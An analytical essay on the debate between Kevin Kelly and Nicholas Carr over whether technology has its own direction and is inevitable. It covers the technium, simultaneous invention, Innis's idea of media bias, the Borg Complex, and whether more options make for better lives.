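# Nicholas Carr and Kevin Kelly on whether technology is inevitable

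## Kevin Kelly's case that technology has its own direction

The American writers Kevin Kelly and Nicholas Carr have argued since 2005 about whether technology develops in a direction of its own and how much people can do about it. Versions of the question are much older. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Instrumentalism is the opposite view, that technologies are neutral tools whose effects depend wholly on their users. Kelly is closer to determinism, though he leaves more to human choice than that view does. Carr rejects Kelly's position but is not an instrumentalist.

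Kelly dropped out of college, wandered through remote villages in Asia and later worked in California on the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people who wanted to live off the land. He co-founded the magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999, according to a profile by the management writer Tom Peters. Carr is a former executive editor of the *Harvard Business Review*. His best-known books are *The Shallows* (2010), which argues that the internet weakens sustained attention, and *The Glass Cage* (2014), about what automation does to people's skills.

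Carr and Kelly's exchanges began in 2005, when Carr used his blog, Rough Type, to attack the enthusiasm of Kelly and others for the web. They disagreed again in 2008 over Carr's magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" In 2010 Carr published *The Shallows* and Kelly published *What Technology Wants*, the fullest statement of his position. In 2011 Carr's blog post about Kelly's ideas led to a long exchange in the comments. From 2012 to 2014 they debated robots and jobs, and in 2018 Carr replied to Kelly's later book *The Inevitable* (2016).

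### The technium and its tendencies

Kelly's argument starts from the fact that technologies depend on one another. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), given the day his book *What Technology Wants* came out and sharing its title, he showed the audience his cellphone and estimated that it required about a thousand other technologies to exist. Those technologies depend on others in turn, and each new tool makes further tools easier to build. Kelly calls the whole system the technium. It includes machines, laws, art, habits and know-how, and the feedback loops by which all of these produce more of themselves.

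A system of this kind can behave in ways that none of its parts does. This is called emergence, and the usual example is the brain, where neurons that cannot think produce thought. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley who disliked *What Technology Wants*, explained this step fairly in *A Severe Maverick Complex*, his 2011 review for The New Republic. Most people accept that a market may "want" something that no buyer or seller wants, and Kelly speaks of technology in the same way, without meaning conscious desire. In the Carnegie Council talk he compared the technium to a plant that leans towards the light, and Salon's review of the book quotes him as calling the technium's wants "tendencies". He claims the technium is only slightly autonomous, but expects its autonomy to grow.

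The tendencies Kelly lists include greater complexity, diversity, specialization and energy density, and more options for people. The first hammer was general-purpose, for example, but toolmakers soon made separate ones for breaking bone and pounding wood. Kelly sees the same tendencies in living things and regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. His main biological evidence is convergence. By his count, eyes evolved independently about 30 times and flapping wings four times, which suggests to him that physics steers life towards a few forms that work. Most biologists are more sceptical of a direction in evolution, and Morozov complained that Kelly made his theory of technology depend on a minority view.

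Kelly's argument about technology does not have to rely on the biology, however, because he also describes directly what shapes technology. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog, he names three influences. The first is physical constraint, along with the tendency of large systems to organize themselves. For example, a society must control fire before it can work metal, and it needs electricity before it can have global communications. The second is historical accident. Early engineers could build an electrical system on alternating current, which favours central power stations, or on direct current, which favours local ones, and their choice would limit what later engineers could build on it. The third is human choice, by individuals and through public policy.

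Kelly compares the result to a person's life. Genes and upbringing set limits, and people decide what sort of person to be within those limits. Everyone who grows up goes through adolescence, but the details differ from one teenager to the next.

### The evidence

Kelly admits that he cannot prove any of this, since proof would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions appeared again. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), he relies instead on three kinds of indirect evidence.

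Kelly's best-known argument is from simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Each later faced accusations of foul play, and Gray's own attorney advised him to give up his claim because the device was not worth serious attention. Kelly adds that at least three other people had already made working models. In *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1981), the historian David Hounshell also treats the episode as an instructive case of simultaneous invention. If Bell had never lived, the world would very probably still have got telephones at about the same time.

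Parallel invention is common. Kelly cites historians who found 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. He also cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, of whom 46% believed that someone had anticipated their work once or twice and another 16% three times or more. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases of parallel discovery and counted how many people had made each one. The counts fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of making the same discovery. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are largely interchangeable.

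The mathematics supports that conclusion better than it supports inevitability. In a Poisson distribution with an average of λ independent discoverers, the probability that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−λ), or about 37% when λ is 1. As more people work on a problem for longer, λ rises and this probability shrinks towards zero. Kelly can therefore conclude from Simonton's curve that a discovery within reach becomes more and more likely with time.

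Kelly's clearest example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept rival physicists from copying one another. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the same formula for calculating the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. Because all six had learned the same pre-war physics, only their last step was independent. That is enough to support the conditional claim Kelly makes most often, that somebody will take the next step once the supporting knowledge and tools exist. He turns to prehistory to address whether the supporting knowledge itself had to develop as it did.

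For most of human history, ideas rarely crossed oceans, so the continents are the closest thing available to separate runs of the same experiment. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 among the three regions, where 1 would mean an identical order. When he added the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53, the correlation was 0.85. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people had to learn to make blades before they could make axes. But Kelly points out that other patterns have no such obvious cause. For instance, pottery always came before metalwork. He concedes that the dates are loose and that there is little hard evidence for or against independent origins.

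Kelly's remaining evidence is a set of steady trends, above all Moore's law, the observation that computer chips halve in size and cost every 18 to 24 months. Gordon Moore himself called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers published a schedule of improvements and then raced to meet it. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), Kelly replies that curves like this one often begin before anybody knows about them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced a similar improvement in calculations per dollar back to about 1900, through five kinds of machine, most of them older than the silicon chip. The cost of reading DNA was already falling exponentially when scientific reviewers said they knew of no evidence for it.

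This is a good reply to the idea that belief alone drives progress. Kelly's other argument is weaker. He said in 2009 that solar cells and batteries had not improved exponentially, even though investors wanted them to, and concluded that exponential improvement must come from the technology itself. Yet in his 2010 talk he cited work by Geoffrey West of the Santa Fe Institute that found exponential improvement in both.

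Kelly accepts that people control the pace of technological change. IBM dominated hard disks and raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year until competitors appeared, then decided to aim for 60%. In American telecommunications, costs halved every 79 months before deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months once fibre was in place. But he thinks technology would have taken the same direction even if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War and invented the microchip.

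Kelly also expected Moore's law to level off, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has since declared in *The End of Moore's Law* that it is over after fifty years. Kelly thinks that when one trend flattens, another takes over and engineers start to measure something new. That may well be how progress works, but it makes the larger trend very hard to refute, because a new measure can always replace one that has stopped improving.

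### What Kelly thinks is inevitable, and what is not

Kelly applies the word "inevitable" only to general forms of technology. In his view, telephones and the internet were inevitable, but the iPhone and Twitter were not. In *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, a Smithsonian Magazine interview about *The Inevitable*, he compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of a single drop but every drop goes downhill.

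The inventor Danny Hillis gave Kelly a rough model of why this is so. Tens of thousands of people may have the idea for an invention at the same time. Perhaps one in ten of them imagines how to do it, one in ten of those works out the practical details, and one in ten of those gets a design to work for long. Usually only one person gets the invention adopted. Because thousands of people share the idea, it will survive the loss of any one of them, but the finished product depends on who builds it, with what money and in which country.

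Kelly himself says that the particulars of a technology can matter more than its general form. Of the six wartime teams that found the formula, only two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Two German physicists working in Paris invented a transistor shortly after Bell Labs did, but France chose to put its research money into nuclear power, and the Paris laboratory closed.

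The transistor story also exposes a gap in the argument. Kelly distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, somebody will eventually build one of almost anything. In the sense that interests him, a technology comes to dominate its field whatever billions of people choose. Simultaneous invention is evidence about who builds things and when. It is much weaker evidence of which inventions society will adopt, and adoption is what people usually care about when they ask whether they had a choice.

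Kelly's test case is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated prototypes in 1938, and AT&T showed a working model at the 1964 World's Fair. AT&T gave up its commercial service, which never had more than about 500 subscribers. When Kelly wrote about the device in 2009, he was talking to his daughter in Shanghai over Skype, but so few people used it that he could not decide whether it had been inevitable. Video calls have since become routine. That fits his theory, though a prediction that allows more than a century to come true is hard to prove wrong.

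*The Inevitable* makes the same case over a shorter period. Kelly writes in his summary that trends already in motion will determine much of the next thirty years. Publishers Weekly's review quotes him on a "bias in the nature of technology" that tilts it in some directions and away from others. He sorts the trends into twelve, and Penguin Random House, the publisher, stresses that he names them with verbs, such as accessing, tracking and sharing, rather than products. "Accessing" is the shift from owning things to using them when needed, which may continue even as individual companies come and go. People who once bought films on tape, for example, now subscribe to Netflix.

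### Objections, and Kelly's answer

David Nye, a historian of technology, reviewed *What Technology Wants* for American Scientist (2011). He asked why the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas never developed the wheel if the sequence of inventions is fixed, and how Japan could adopt the gun and then give it up for several centuries. Kelly had already argued that because archaeologists have found no wheels in the ancient Americas, apart from toys, people there were probably not borrowing from the Old World, so the inventions made in both places count as independent. This supports his evidence but doesn't explain why the wheel was missing. He could add that guns eventually returned to Japan. But if "inevitable" allows for delays of several centuries, the people who lived during them might fairly say that their society had made a choice.

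Salon's reviewer suspected that hindsight makes inventions look inevitable, because anyone looking back will find that conditions were right for whatever happened. Kelly's best defence is the comparison between continents, since it draws on several histories rather than one. Joseph Reagle (2010), in a review also titled *What Technology Wants*, admired the detail on parallel invention but thought that Kelly had largely ignored decades of scholarship on determinism. Morozov criticised Kelly more harshly on the same point. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul had already used simultaneous invention to argue that technology was autonomous, a prospect he found alarming.

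Morozov's more serious complaint is that talk of evolution hides the people who make decisions. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he says beat a better layout because it reached the market earlier and had stronger backers. Kelly can call this a historical accident, but Morozov's question about Facebook is harder for him to answer. Facebook was then changing what its users could expect to keep private, and Morozov asked whether this was an "ordained trajectory" or a company trying to increase its profits.

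Nye wrote that if technology forces progress along a set path, there is little need for regulation or oversight, and little point in either. Bookforum's reviewer likewise thought that a preordained path seemed to relieve people of political responsibility.

Kelly answers that knowing the direction of technology gives people more control over the particulars. Parents who know that adolescence is coming can prepare for it. If everyone will one day have their genome sequenced, schools can start teaching genetics now, and lawmakers can decide who may see the results. In *Expansion of Free Will*, another essay on his blog, he argues that some kind of global network was bound to arrive but that people still choose whether it is open or closed. He writes that the power to clone a human being will inevitably grow, but that societies may decide not to use it. He does rule out stopping a general form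 of technology by banning it. He told Smithsonian Magazine that prohibition does not work and that people can steer a technology only by engaging with it.

So Nye's charge is too strong as a description of what Kelly recommends, which includes a good deal of law and public policy. But that policy has to start from Kelly's judgement of what is coming anyway. For instance, he expects location tracking in every electronic device and leaves open only how people will use it. A parliament that accepted this forecast would debate who may see the data, but would have no reason to ask whether phones should collect it.

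## Carr's reply that technology has biases but no will

On Carr's view, that parliament would still have good reason to ask whether phones should collect the data. He developed his position over more than a decade, in blog posts, an online forum and his books. He accepts that technologies push people in particular directions, often strongly, but denies that technology has purposes of its own or that the results are inevitable.

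### The web as a moral force

The dispute began with Kelly's (2005) article *We Are the Web*, in *Wired*'s August 2005 issue. Kelly looked back on the ten years since the browser company Netscape went public and admitted that almost everyone, himself included, had misjudged the web. *Wired* had expected something like television with 5,000 channels, and nobody had foreseen how much of the content ordinary users would make. Kelly then predicted that over the next ten years the internet, the devices attached to it and the people using them would become one planet-sized computer, which he called the Machine.

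Kelly thought that by 2015 the Machine would clear out spam and viruses by itself, and that desktop operating systems would hardly matter because programmers would write for the web instead. The Machine would take over any task that people did more than twice, and many people would feel lobotomized when cut off from it. People who have mislaid a phone may agree with the last prediction, but spam and desktop operating systems are still here. Kelly's remark that people who tagged their photographs on the website Flickr were teaching the Machine to name images has held up very well, since researchers later trained image-recognition software on labelled photographs from the web.

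Kelly compared the birth of the Machine to the age of Confucius and the Buddha. In October, Carr replied in *The amorality of Web 2.0*, on Rough Type, that this was "the language of rapture". He did not object to people seeking transcendence, but he thought that seeking it in the web spoiled their judgement. He argued that no decent person wants to worship something amoral, so people who hope the web will raise human consciousness have to treat it as a moral force. They then take participation and amateurism to be good by definition, and don't ask whether the effects might on balance be bad.

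Carr's test case was Wikipedia, which Kelly had described as helping to teach the Machine. Carr quoted its entries on Bill Gates and Jane Fonda at length and called the Gates entry garbage. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *nicholas carr on "the amorality of web 2.0"* (2005) objected that his quotations were highly selective. Carr replied in the comments under his post that an encyclopedia should be judged by its weakest entries and that these were the first two he had looked at, though two entries are still a small sample.

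His economic argument was stronger. Amateurs' free work can drive professionals out of business without being better than their paid work. Newspapers were already laying off staff, and Carr feared that the web would leave people with fewer choices. Nobody has to intend this, which is what he meant by calling the web "a machine, not a Machine". It has no will, and it changes the economics of culture whether or not the change is good. Carr claimed that a free encyclopedia undercuts a paid one whatever its users intend, whereas an instrumentalist would say that its effects depend on how people use it.

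Kelly replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the post but not with its last paragraph, where Carr called the web amoral. Kelly had once thought technology was neutral, but after three years of study he had "reluctantly concluded" that it was a moral force for good. He was writing a book to argue this, which became *What Technology Wants*.

In *Creepy Futures*, the linguist Geoff Nunberg (2016) looked back on the exchange and found little to object to in Carr's post, which many people had contested at the time. Users had indeed produced enormous amounts of content, but data scientists who studied it found fragmented and polarized groups, and corporate voices were increasingly drowning out the amateurs.

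### Whether a crowd can have an idea

In 2010 Carr and Kelly argued about collective intelligence in an online forum for *Digital Nation*, a documentary in the PBS series Frontline. PBS dated all the posts 2 February, but their content makes the order fairly clear.

Carr (2010), in *Nicholas Carr responds to Rushkoff*, wrote that "only an individual can have an idea". Crowds do well at routine work that people can divide into many small pieces, such as finding bugs in software or summarizing facts for an encyclopedia. They do badly at art, where somebody has to make the pieces fit together. Carr noticed that enthusiasts still cited the same two successes as five years earlier, Wikipedia and open-source software.

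In *Kevin Kelly responds to Nick Carr*, Kelly (2010) said that people who write a film script together often can't tell which of them thought of something, so it seems natural to credit the team. He asked where a team ends and a crowd begins, if a team can have an idea.

In a longer post Kelly separated two claims. People can test the first, that individuals make better art than teams, for instance by asking an audience to guess which works came from a team. Carr's more radical claim was that collective creation does not exist, only individual creation added together. Kelly answered that no single neuron has an idea either, and he found it strange to accept emergence in a brain but not in a group. He also suspected Carr of making his claim true by definition, since if only a human mind can produce an idea, no evidence about groups could count against it. So Kelly asked Carr what evidence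 would change his mind.

In *Nick Carr responds to Kevin Kelly*, Carr (2010) asked in turn for a scientific account of Kelly's "transcendence". Kelly said he meant a higher level of organization, as when cells form an organism that does things no single cell can. He said that he and Carr agreed, and asked what large groups on the internet had made that individuals could not. Carr asked him much the same question, requesting examples of useful products or services that began with a large internet crowd rather than with one person or a few.

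The neuron argument refutes the principle that a whole cannot have what its parts lack. It doesn't show that crowds have ideas, because many collections, such as heaps of sand, have none. Kelly also asks whether a group can hold a belief that none of its members holds. A court can, if it votes point by point. Suppose a defendant is liable only if three things are true, and each of three judges rejects a different one and accepts the other two. Each point then wins by two votes to one, so the court must find the defendant liable, although no judge thinks so. Carr could fairly reply that people designed the voting rule, and that such a verdict is not the creative insight he had in mind.

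The argument in Kelly's book depends on emergence at a still higher level, that of the technium, though this connection is an inference because neither man mentioned the technium in these posts. If Carr's principle held everywhere, the technium could want only the sum of what the people in it want. The neuron argument removes that obstacle, but Kelly must still show that the technium is organized in a way that produces its own tendencies. This is a weaker claim than the one he defended in the forum, because a system can have tendencies without having ideas. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards.

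### Agency without autonomy

Carr's doubts about crowds might suggest that he puts everything down to individual choice. His other writing from 2010 shows otherwise.

When Apple launched the iPad, the writer Cory Doctorow attacked it as a sealed device that would run only software Apple approved. In Rough Type's *The iPad Luddites*, Carr sympathized but told Doctorow and his allies that what they disliked was progress. He argued that people support progress while it suits them, but "progress doesn't care about ideology". He also proposed that as a tool becomes more refined, its users tend to lose control over how it works. Early radios could transmit as well as receive, and early phonographs could record, but both became simple entertainment boxes for the living room.

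This sounds a good deal like Kelly, yet Kelly asked for the evidence. In a comment, he asked whether charcoal really offers more creative scope than a Mac with Photoshop. It's a good counterexample, and it shows how easily anyone can find a trend by choosing the cases. Radios fit Carr's tendency, but phones turned most of their owners into photographers. Carr's version differs from Kelly's in one respect, because he gives manufacturers and marketers a part in deciding what most buyers will get.

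*The Shallows* takes up determinism. In Scientific American's *Chain links*, the science writer John Horgan wrote that the book's most disturbing proposition was that people are not freely choosing their new information technologies. Carr quotes the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who called people "the sex organs of the machine world", meaning that machines rely on people to reproduce. But Carr also attributes much of the pressure to a company's motives. Google shows more ads when people view more pages, so it designs its search engine to keep them clicking.

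The historian Leo Marx took a view close to the opposite of determinism, writing that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." The New Atlantis quoted him in a 2010 post as a rebuke to Kelly's forthcoming book. Historians often write that the cotton-picking machine set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern American cities. Marx objected that this treats a machine as the cause and distracts from the social and political relations that were responsible. A commenter on the post, whom the next commenter identified as Carr, granted that people can mistake "agency for autonomy" but argued that Marx "goes too far in the other direction".

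The distinction between agency and autonomy explains much of Carr's position. A thing has agency in this sense if it makes a difference to what happens, and autonomy if it directs itself. The cotton picker had agency because it changed what landowners could profitably do, even though landowners decided to buy it. Kelly claims both for the technium. The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* quotes him calling it "a persistent system with agency" that "began to exercise some autonomy". Carr accepts that it has agency but not that it has autonomy. In a later argument about robots, he said that only people have volition.

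### "Only the beginning"

Carr made his clearest statement in October 2018, after Kelly had written in *Wired*'s 25th-anniversary issue that the internet's main event had barely started. In Rough Type's *The future's so bright, I gotta wear blinders*, Carr pointed out that Kelly had made the same claim in "We Are the Web" and *The Inevitable*, and he thought it was plainly untrue. Computer networks dated from the 1950s, and the web was a quarter-century old. Since about 2000, he wrote, the consequences of connecting people by computer had changed in degree but not in kind.

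Carr objected most to the phrase's use as an excuse. If progress has hardly begun, people can dismiss any harm as a temporary fault that engineers will soon fix, and any limit on a technology company as an obstacle to a better future. Carr saw this pattern in Mark Zuckerberg's responses to Facebook's problems over the years.

Events have supported Kelly more than Carr on the chronology. In July 2026, Carr warned the journalist John Patrick Pullen, in *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, that AI summaries and imitations could overwhelm original work. That danger hardly existed when Carr wrote that the contours of the digital era were clear. But his point about excuses still holds, because a harm that people suffer today is no less serious even if it comes early in a technology's history.

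Carr replaced Kelly's idea that technology has a direction with one from the Canadian historian Harold Innis, who argued around 1950 that every system of communication has biases. A medium pushes people to communicate in certain ways, and so affects how they think. Carr's example is personal correspondence, which changed as people moved from letters to emails and then to messages on their phones. "A bias is an inclination," he wrote. Its effects can be strong without being inevitable, and people can temper them through awareness and resistance.

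A bias need not be harmful. Carr told Pullen that physics determined how much music would fit on a long-playing record, and that the format let musicians go beyond the single song. It encouraged longer works but did not require them.

Carr then asked whether communication technology as a whole has a bias. He wrote that enthusiasts like Kelly believe it favours freedom, democracy and social harmony. Innis thought that improvements in communication make it harder for people to understand one another, and Carr suspected that Innis's view would prove more accurate. Carr returned to Innis's warning in "The Tyranny of Now", a 2025 essay for The New Atlantis.

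### The Borg Complex

The 2018 post borrows the label "Borg Complex" from Michael Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture. The Borg are aliens in *Star Trek* who absorb other species and tell them that resistance is futile. In The Frailest Thing's *borg complex a primer* (2013), Sacasas diagnoses the complex in anyone who says or assumes that resisting technology is futile. He lists eight symptoms, such as using "Luddite" as a casual slur and announcing a bleak future for those who refuse to adapt. Kelly is one of his examples, though a cheerful and unmilitant one. Sacasas notes that the diagnosis does not prove a prediction wrong. Like Bookforum's reviewer, he worries that talk of inevitability lets people avoid responsibility. He also says it ends discussion.

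Some of the predictions failed. In The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, a 2021 talk, Sacasas recalls that the software executive Phil Libin tried Google Glass and predicted that within three years it would seem barbaric to go without glasses that display information. The product never caught on, though Kelly could reply, as with the picture phone, that such glasses may yet become normal. Sacasas also quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who warns that people see the technologies that won and forget the alternatives. Similarly, in a passage that the blogger Jim Nielsen quotes, Carr writes that as older generations die, their knowledge of what a new technology displaced is lost, and only the sense of gain remains.

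Sacasas discussed AI in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, a 2025 piece in The Convivial Society. Ohio State University had made AI use mandatory, and Purdue University had made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. He asked why people who think AI is inevitable work so hard to impose it. The question is fair but doesn't settle whether AI is inevitable, because a company can believe that a technology is coming and still spend heavily to get there first, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. The university rules matter more as evidence about adoption, because when students have to use AI to graduate, their use doesn't show that people would have taken it up anyway.

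### How far a bias differs from a direction

Kelly also says that technology has biases. He told Smithsonian Magazine that by "inevitable" he meant a "general drift or leaning", which is very close to Carr's "inclination". The two men disagree about what follows from a bias. The New Atlantis quotes an essay in which Kelly says that he would not design a massively surveilled world, or even desire one, but that mass surveillance "is coming either way because that is the bias of digital technology". He thinks it would be hell if ordinary people could not watch the watchers, so he wants surveillance to run in both directions. On Carr's definition, a bias makes an outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, so Kelly is wrong to conclude from the bias that mass surveillance is coming either way.

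Kelly could reasonably reply that even a modest bias can produce near-certainty over time. Suppose a society has a 5% chance each year of adopting some technology and never gives it up afterwards. The chance that it holds out for a century is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Resistance that cut the yearly chance of adoption to 0.5% would raise that chance to about 61%, but the society would still adopt the technology eventually. Carr's position is much stronger if societies can also abandon the technology. If they do so at the same rate of 5% a year, each society will use it only about half the time in the long run.

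Much therefore depends on whether people can undo what they have adopted. Electricity would be hard to give up because so much else now runs on it, but it would be easier to end a business practice, such as selling advertisements based on what people read.

Carr also attributes the bias partly to the financial and political interests of the companies and governments that spread a medium. He told Pullen that internet companies make money when people keep shifting their attention, since every shift is another chance to show an advertisement and to learn what triggers their behaviour. If that is the cause, a law or a different way of charging could change the bias without removing the network. Kelly might accept such a law as a choice about particulars, but he treats mass surveillance itself as inevitable, and Carr's account gives no reason to think it is.

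Carr is closest to Kelly when he follows Innis in suspecting that better communication generally makes understanding harder. Like Kelly, he is then claiming that a whole class of technologies tends in one direction, though he expects a worse outcome. That claim needs the kind of broad historical evidence that Kelly at least tried to collect, and in 2018 Carr offered little more than a brief look at recent events.

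Some of Carr's answers to Pullen were relevant to whether the course of AI is inevitable, although Pullen did not ask him that question. Carr said that people who rely on AI summaries become less able to engage with the originals and so rely on the summaries more, which gives writers and musicians less reason to produce serious work. Discussing the algorithms that now stand between journalists and their readers, he said it was "very hard to see how you escape the dynamic". In 2018 he had called for awareness and resistance. Asked in 2026 what made him hopeful for journalism, he said he found it hard to imagine human curiosity going away.

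## Whether more technology means more choice, and whether people can refuse it

Kelly thinks technology is heading in a definite direction and that the direction is good. He judges how good it is by options, meaning the number of things a person could do or become. Carr attacked that measure in a 2011 blog post, and Kelly defended it at length in the comments.

### Mozart's piano

Carr was responding to an interview that Kelly, who became a Christian in 1979, gave to Katelyn Beaty of *Christianity Today*. Kelly told her that the good in technology lies mainly in the choices it offers. He defined love as helping other people achieve some possibility, which makes inventing a way of loving strangers. He said that Mozart needed a piano, and that some children alive today are waiting for an instrument nobody has invented. He concluded that people are "obligated to materialize as many inventions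 as possible, to hurry", so that everyone has a great chance of discovering and sharing their gifts.

Kelly admitted that people tend to destroy about as much as they create. When Beaty asked whether he had calculated the difference, he said he hadn't, but that a gain of a tenth or even a hundredth of a percent a year would be enough. Compounded over a thousand years, a gain of 0.1% a year multiplies a quantity by about 2.7, but a loss of 0.1% a year shrinks it by nearly two-thirds, so Kelly needs evidence that the balance is positive. He cited long-term trends, including less disease, more literacy and fewer war casualties per head.

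In *God, Kevin Kelly and the myth of choices*, Carr accepted that technology probably gives people in general more choices, but objected that Kelly spoke as though it never took any away. Homer composed epics in his head, and Carr thought that a Homer born today could not. A Mozart born 300 years earlier might have lacked the means to use his gifts, but Carr thought it absurd to suppose that one born 300 years later would have written the same great works, because the world in which the piano is played has changed. Carr thought nobody could know whether any particular baby would have the best chance of fulfilling her potential if technological progress reversed, stalled, advanced slowly or accelerated. In his view, Kelly could claim at most that technology tends to open more choices for more people, which is a practical argument rather than a moral one.

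Kelly replied that this was "precisely my argument". He accepted that buggy and whip makers had lost their opportunities, and claimed only "a very tiny net gain in options", which he said adds up to progress over time. He still held that a modern Mozart could make a career of writing symphonies and operas, because people do so today. Carr asked why Mozart's gifts, if they would survive a move forward in time, would not survive a move backward, given that there was music before the piano. Kelly answered that tools accumulate, so a composer today has every instrument Mozart had, while a composer in 1456 had no piano.

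Kelly is right about the tools. But a career like Mozart's also required patrons and an audience for new operas, and the piano's survival doesn't bring those back. Homer is a weaker example for Carr. A reader named Stewart Dinnage, commenting on Carr's follow-up post, *Is technology a moral force?*, asked whether Homer was even one person and pointed out that people know the poems only because somebody wrote them down.

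### Individuals and averages

Carr noticed that Kelly had weakened his claim. In the interview Kelly had wanted a great chance for every person, but in the comments he defended a "greater chance", which he illustrated with a human picked at random. Carr complained that he had asked about a real child and got an answer about a theoretical one. He asked whether Kelly's God was one who loves each of his creatures or a "God as Statistician". Kelly said that an omniscient God could think in both ways, and conceded that progress may not touch every individual.

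Carr was right that the claim had changed, but the weaker version still matters to individuals. A doctor who recommends a vaccine cannot say whether it will help a particular child either, and parents accept the average benefit as a good reason to vaccinate. The average becomes a poor guide when people know more about the child. A family of whip makers in 1900 could reasonably expect the car to harm their children's prospects, whatever it did for other children.

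Kelly's answer about the baby is less convincing. He said that people picked at random from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago would have had steadily better chances of fulfilment. This compares life at different dates, but Carr had asked about how fast technology changes. A woman may be better off in 2011 than she would have been in 1911 and still suffer if what she learned at twenty is useless by forty. Kelly gave no evidence about the effects of speed to support the duty to hurry, though he could fairly say that each year of delay leaves some people without an invention that would have helped them.

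Another reader, Seth Finkelstein, thought Carr's scepticism went too far. By the same reasoning, he wrote, nobody could call it good to pull a child out of the path of a car, since the child might grow up to be a mass murderer. Carr answered with a caricature of his own, in which Kelly argues that cars give people more options by saving time, so everyone has a duty to make them as fast as possible. "What about the child in the road?" Carr asked. Finkelstein had a point, because people must act on likely effects even when they cannot be certain. But Carr's answer improves on his original argument, because a driver can see the child, and a foreseeable harm is a reason to slow down even if the average traveller gains from speed.

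### Poor villages and hunter-gatherers

Kelly thought he and Carr disagreed mainly because of what he had seen. He had spent years among people with very little technology, and he remembered thousands of boys and girls who passed their childhoods behind an ox or a flock of sheep, "wanting wanting wanting to leave". By his estimate, 99% of people in such societies farmed or herded. He wrote that Homer was one in a million, and that the other million Greeks had no such luck. The villagers he knew seemed content, but they generally agreed that they had not fulfilled their potential and encouraged their children to live differently.

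This is the best evidence in the exchange, and the parents' advice is especially convincing because they had no theory to defend. But Kelly's figures are guesses, and the children he describes had not yet left, so he could report what they hoped for but not what they later found. He also suggested asking people today when they would prefer to live, and predicted that the most fulfilled would choose the most recent times. He cited no such survey, and people who are doing well now have an obvious reason to prefer the present.

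Carr then raised a problem he said he struggled with. Technology has reduced the share of people who suffer physically, but it has also allowed the population to grow enormously. If 80 out of 100 people suffer at first and 200 out of 1,000 do later, the share falls from 80% to 20% while the number rises from 80 to 200. Carr asked whether technology is good because a smaller percentage suffer or bad because more people do. Anyone who considers only the share must treat the 120 extra sufferers as no loss. Considering only the number ignores the increase from 20 to 800 in people who do not suffer, and it implies that an empty world would be best.

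Kelly agreed that progress in percentages alone would not be very robust. He argued that there had been progress in absolute numbers too, because even the rural poor of the industrial age were better off than hunter-gatherers. That doesn't answer Carr, since the 200 could be better off than their ancestors and still suffer. Carr also asked how Kelly knew this, and said recent research suggested that many hunter-gatherers had led good lives, even idyllic ones in some ways. Kelly replied that he had read the research carefully, that nobody who did it would use the word "idyllic", and that very few people go on living that way if they have a choice. Neither man named a study. The fact that people leave gives Kelly's view some support, but people also leave because they have lost their land or because their neighbours have gone.

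### Whether options measure a good life

Carr's last objection was that the number of options is not the only measure of how rich a life is. Kelly had already conceded something like this in *What Technology Wants*, where he wrote that the Amish, Christian communities that restrict their use of modern technology, are more content than city people who embrace it. But he thinks that in return for this contentment they give up the chance to discover who else they could become. He believes people could perfect a way of life only if human nature were fixed, but he thinks it keeps changing, partly because of technology.

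Kelly also argues that a choice is good in itself. He imagines a technology that makes 100 people immortal and kills one other person early. Even if the benefit and the harm cancelled out, he writes, the existence of the choice would tip the balance towards good. But the choice belongs to whoever decides to use the technology, and the person who dies may have no say.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar and Christian who blogged for The New Atlantis, questioned a more basic part of Kelly's argument than Carr did. He doubted Kelly's assumption that people already know their potential and lack only the means to fulfil it. Francis of Assisi gave away his wealth and limited his choices on purpose, and believed this brought him riches he could not have found any other way. In *Of Gods And Tech*, the blogger Andrew Sullivan was impatient with Carr for associating every innovation with loss, but he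 saw the value of Jacobs's point.

Kelly could answer that Francis had wealth to give up, so his poverty was a choice, unlike that of a peasant born poor. He says something similar about the Amish, whose way of life he thinks would mean little to poor farmers in China or India. This is a good reason to want people to start with options, but it doesn't make the number of options a measure of how well a life goes. By that measure, Francis's life got worse when he gave up his wealth, though he believed it got better.

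### How the Amish refuse

Kelly can also say that people are free to decline any option they don't want, as he did himself. In 2010 he had no smartphone, laptop or broadcast television, and he cycled more often than he drove. He told Beaty that he kept his technological choices to a minimum to get more done.

Kelly's *Amish Hackers* describes how the Amish decide as a group whether to accept a technology. An enthusiast asks his bishop for permission to try a new device and promises to give it up if the community decides against it. Neighbours and bishops then watch how it affects families, and the bishops can still ban it years later. They banned credit cards after a trial because farmers had run up debts that their relatives had to help repay. Many households stay off the electricity grid because it would tie them to the town, but Amish workshops run power saws and sanders on compressed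 air. When a descendant of the Amish complained on Carr's blog that most people misunderstand their reasons, Carr defended Kelly's chapter on them as "very good".

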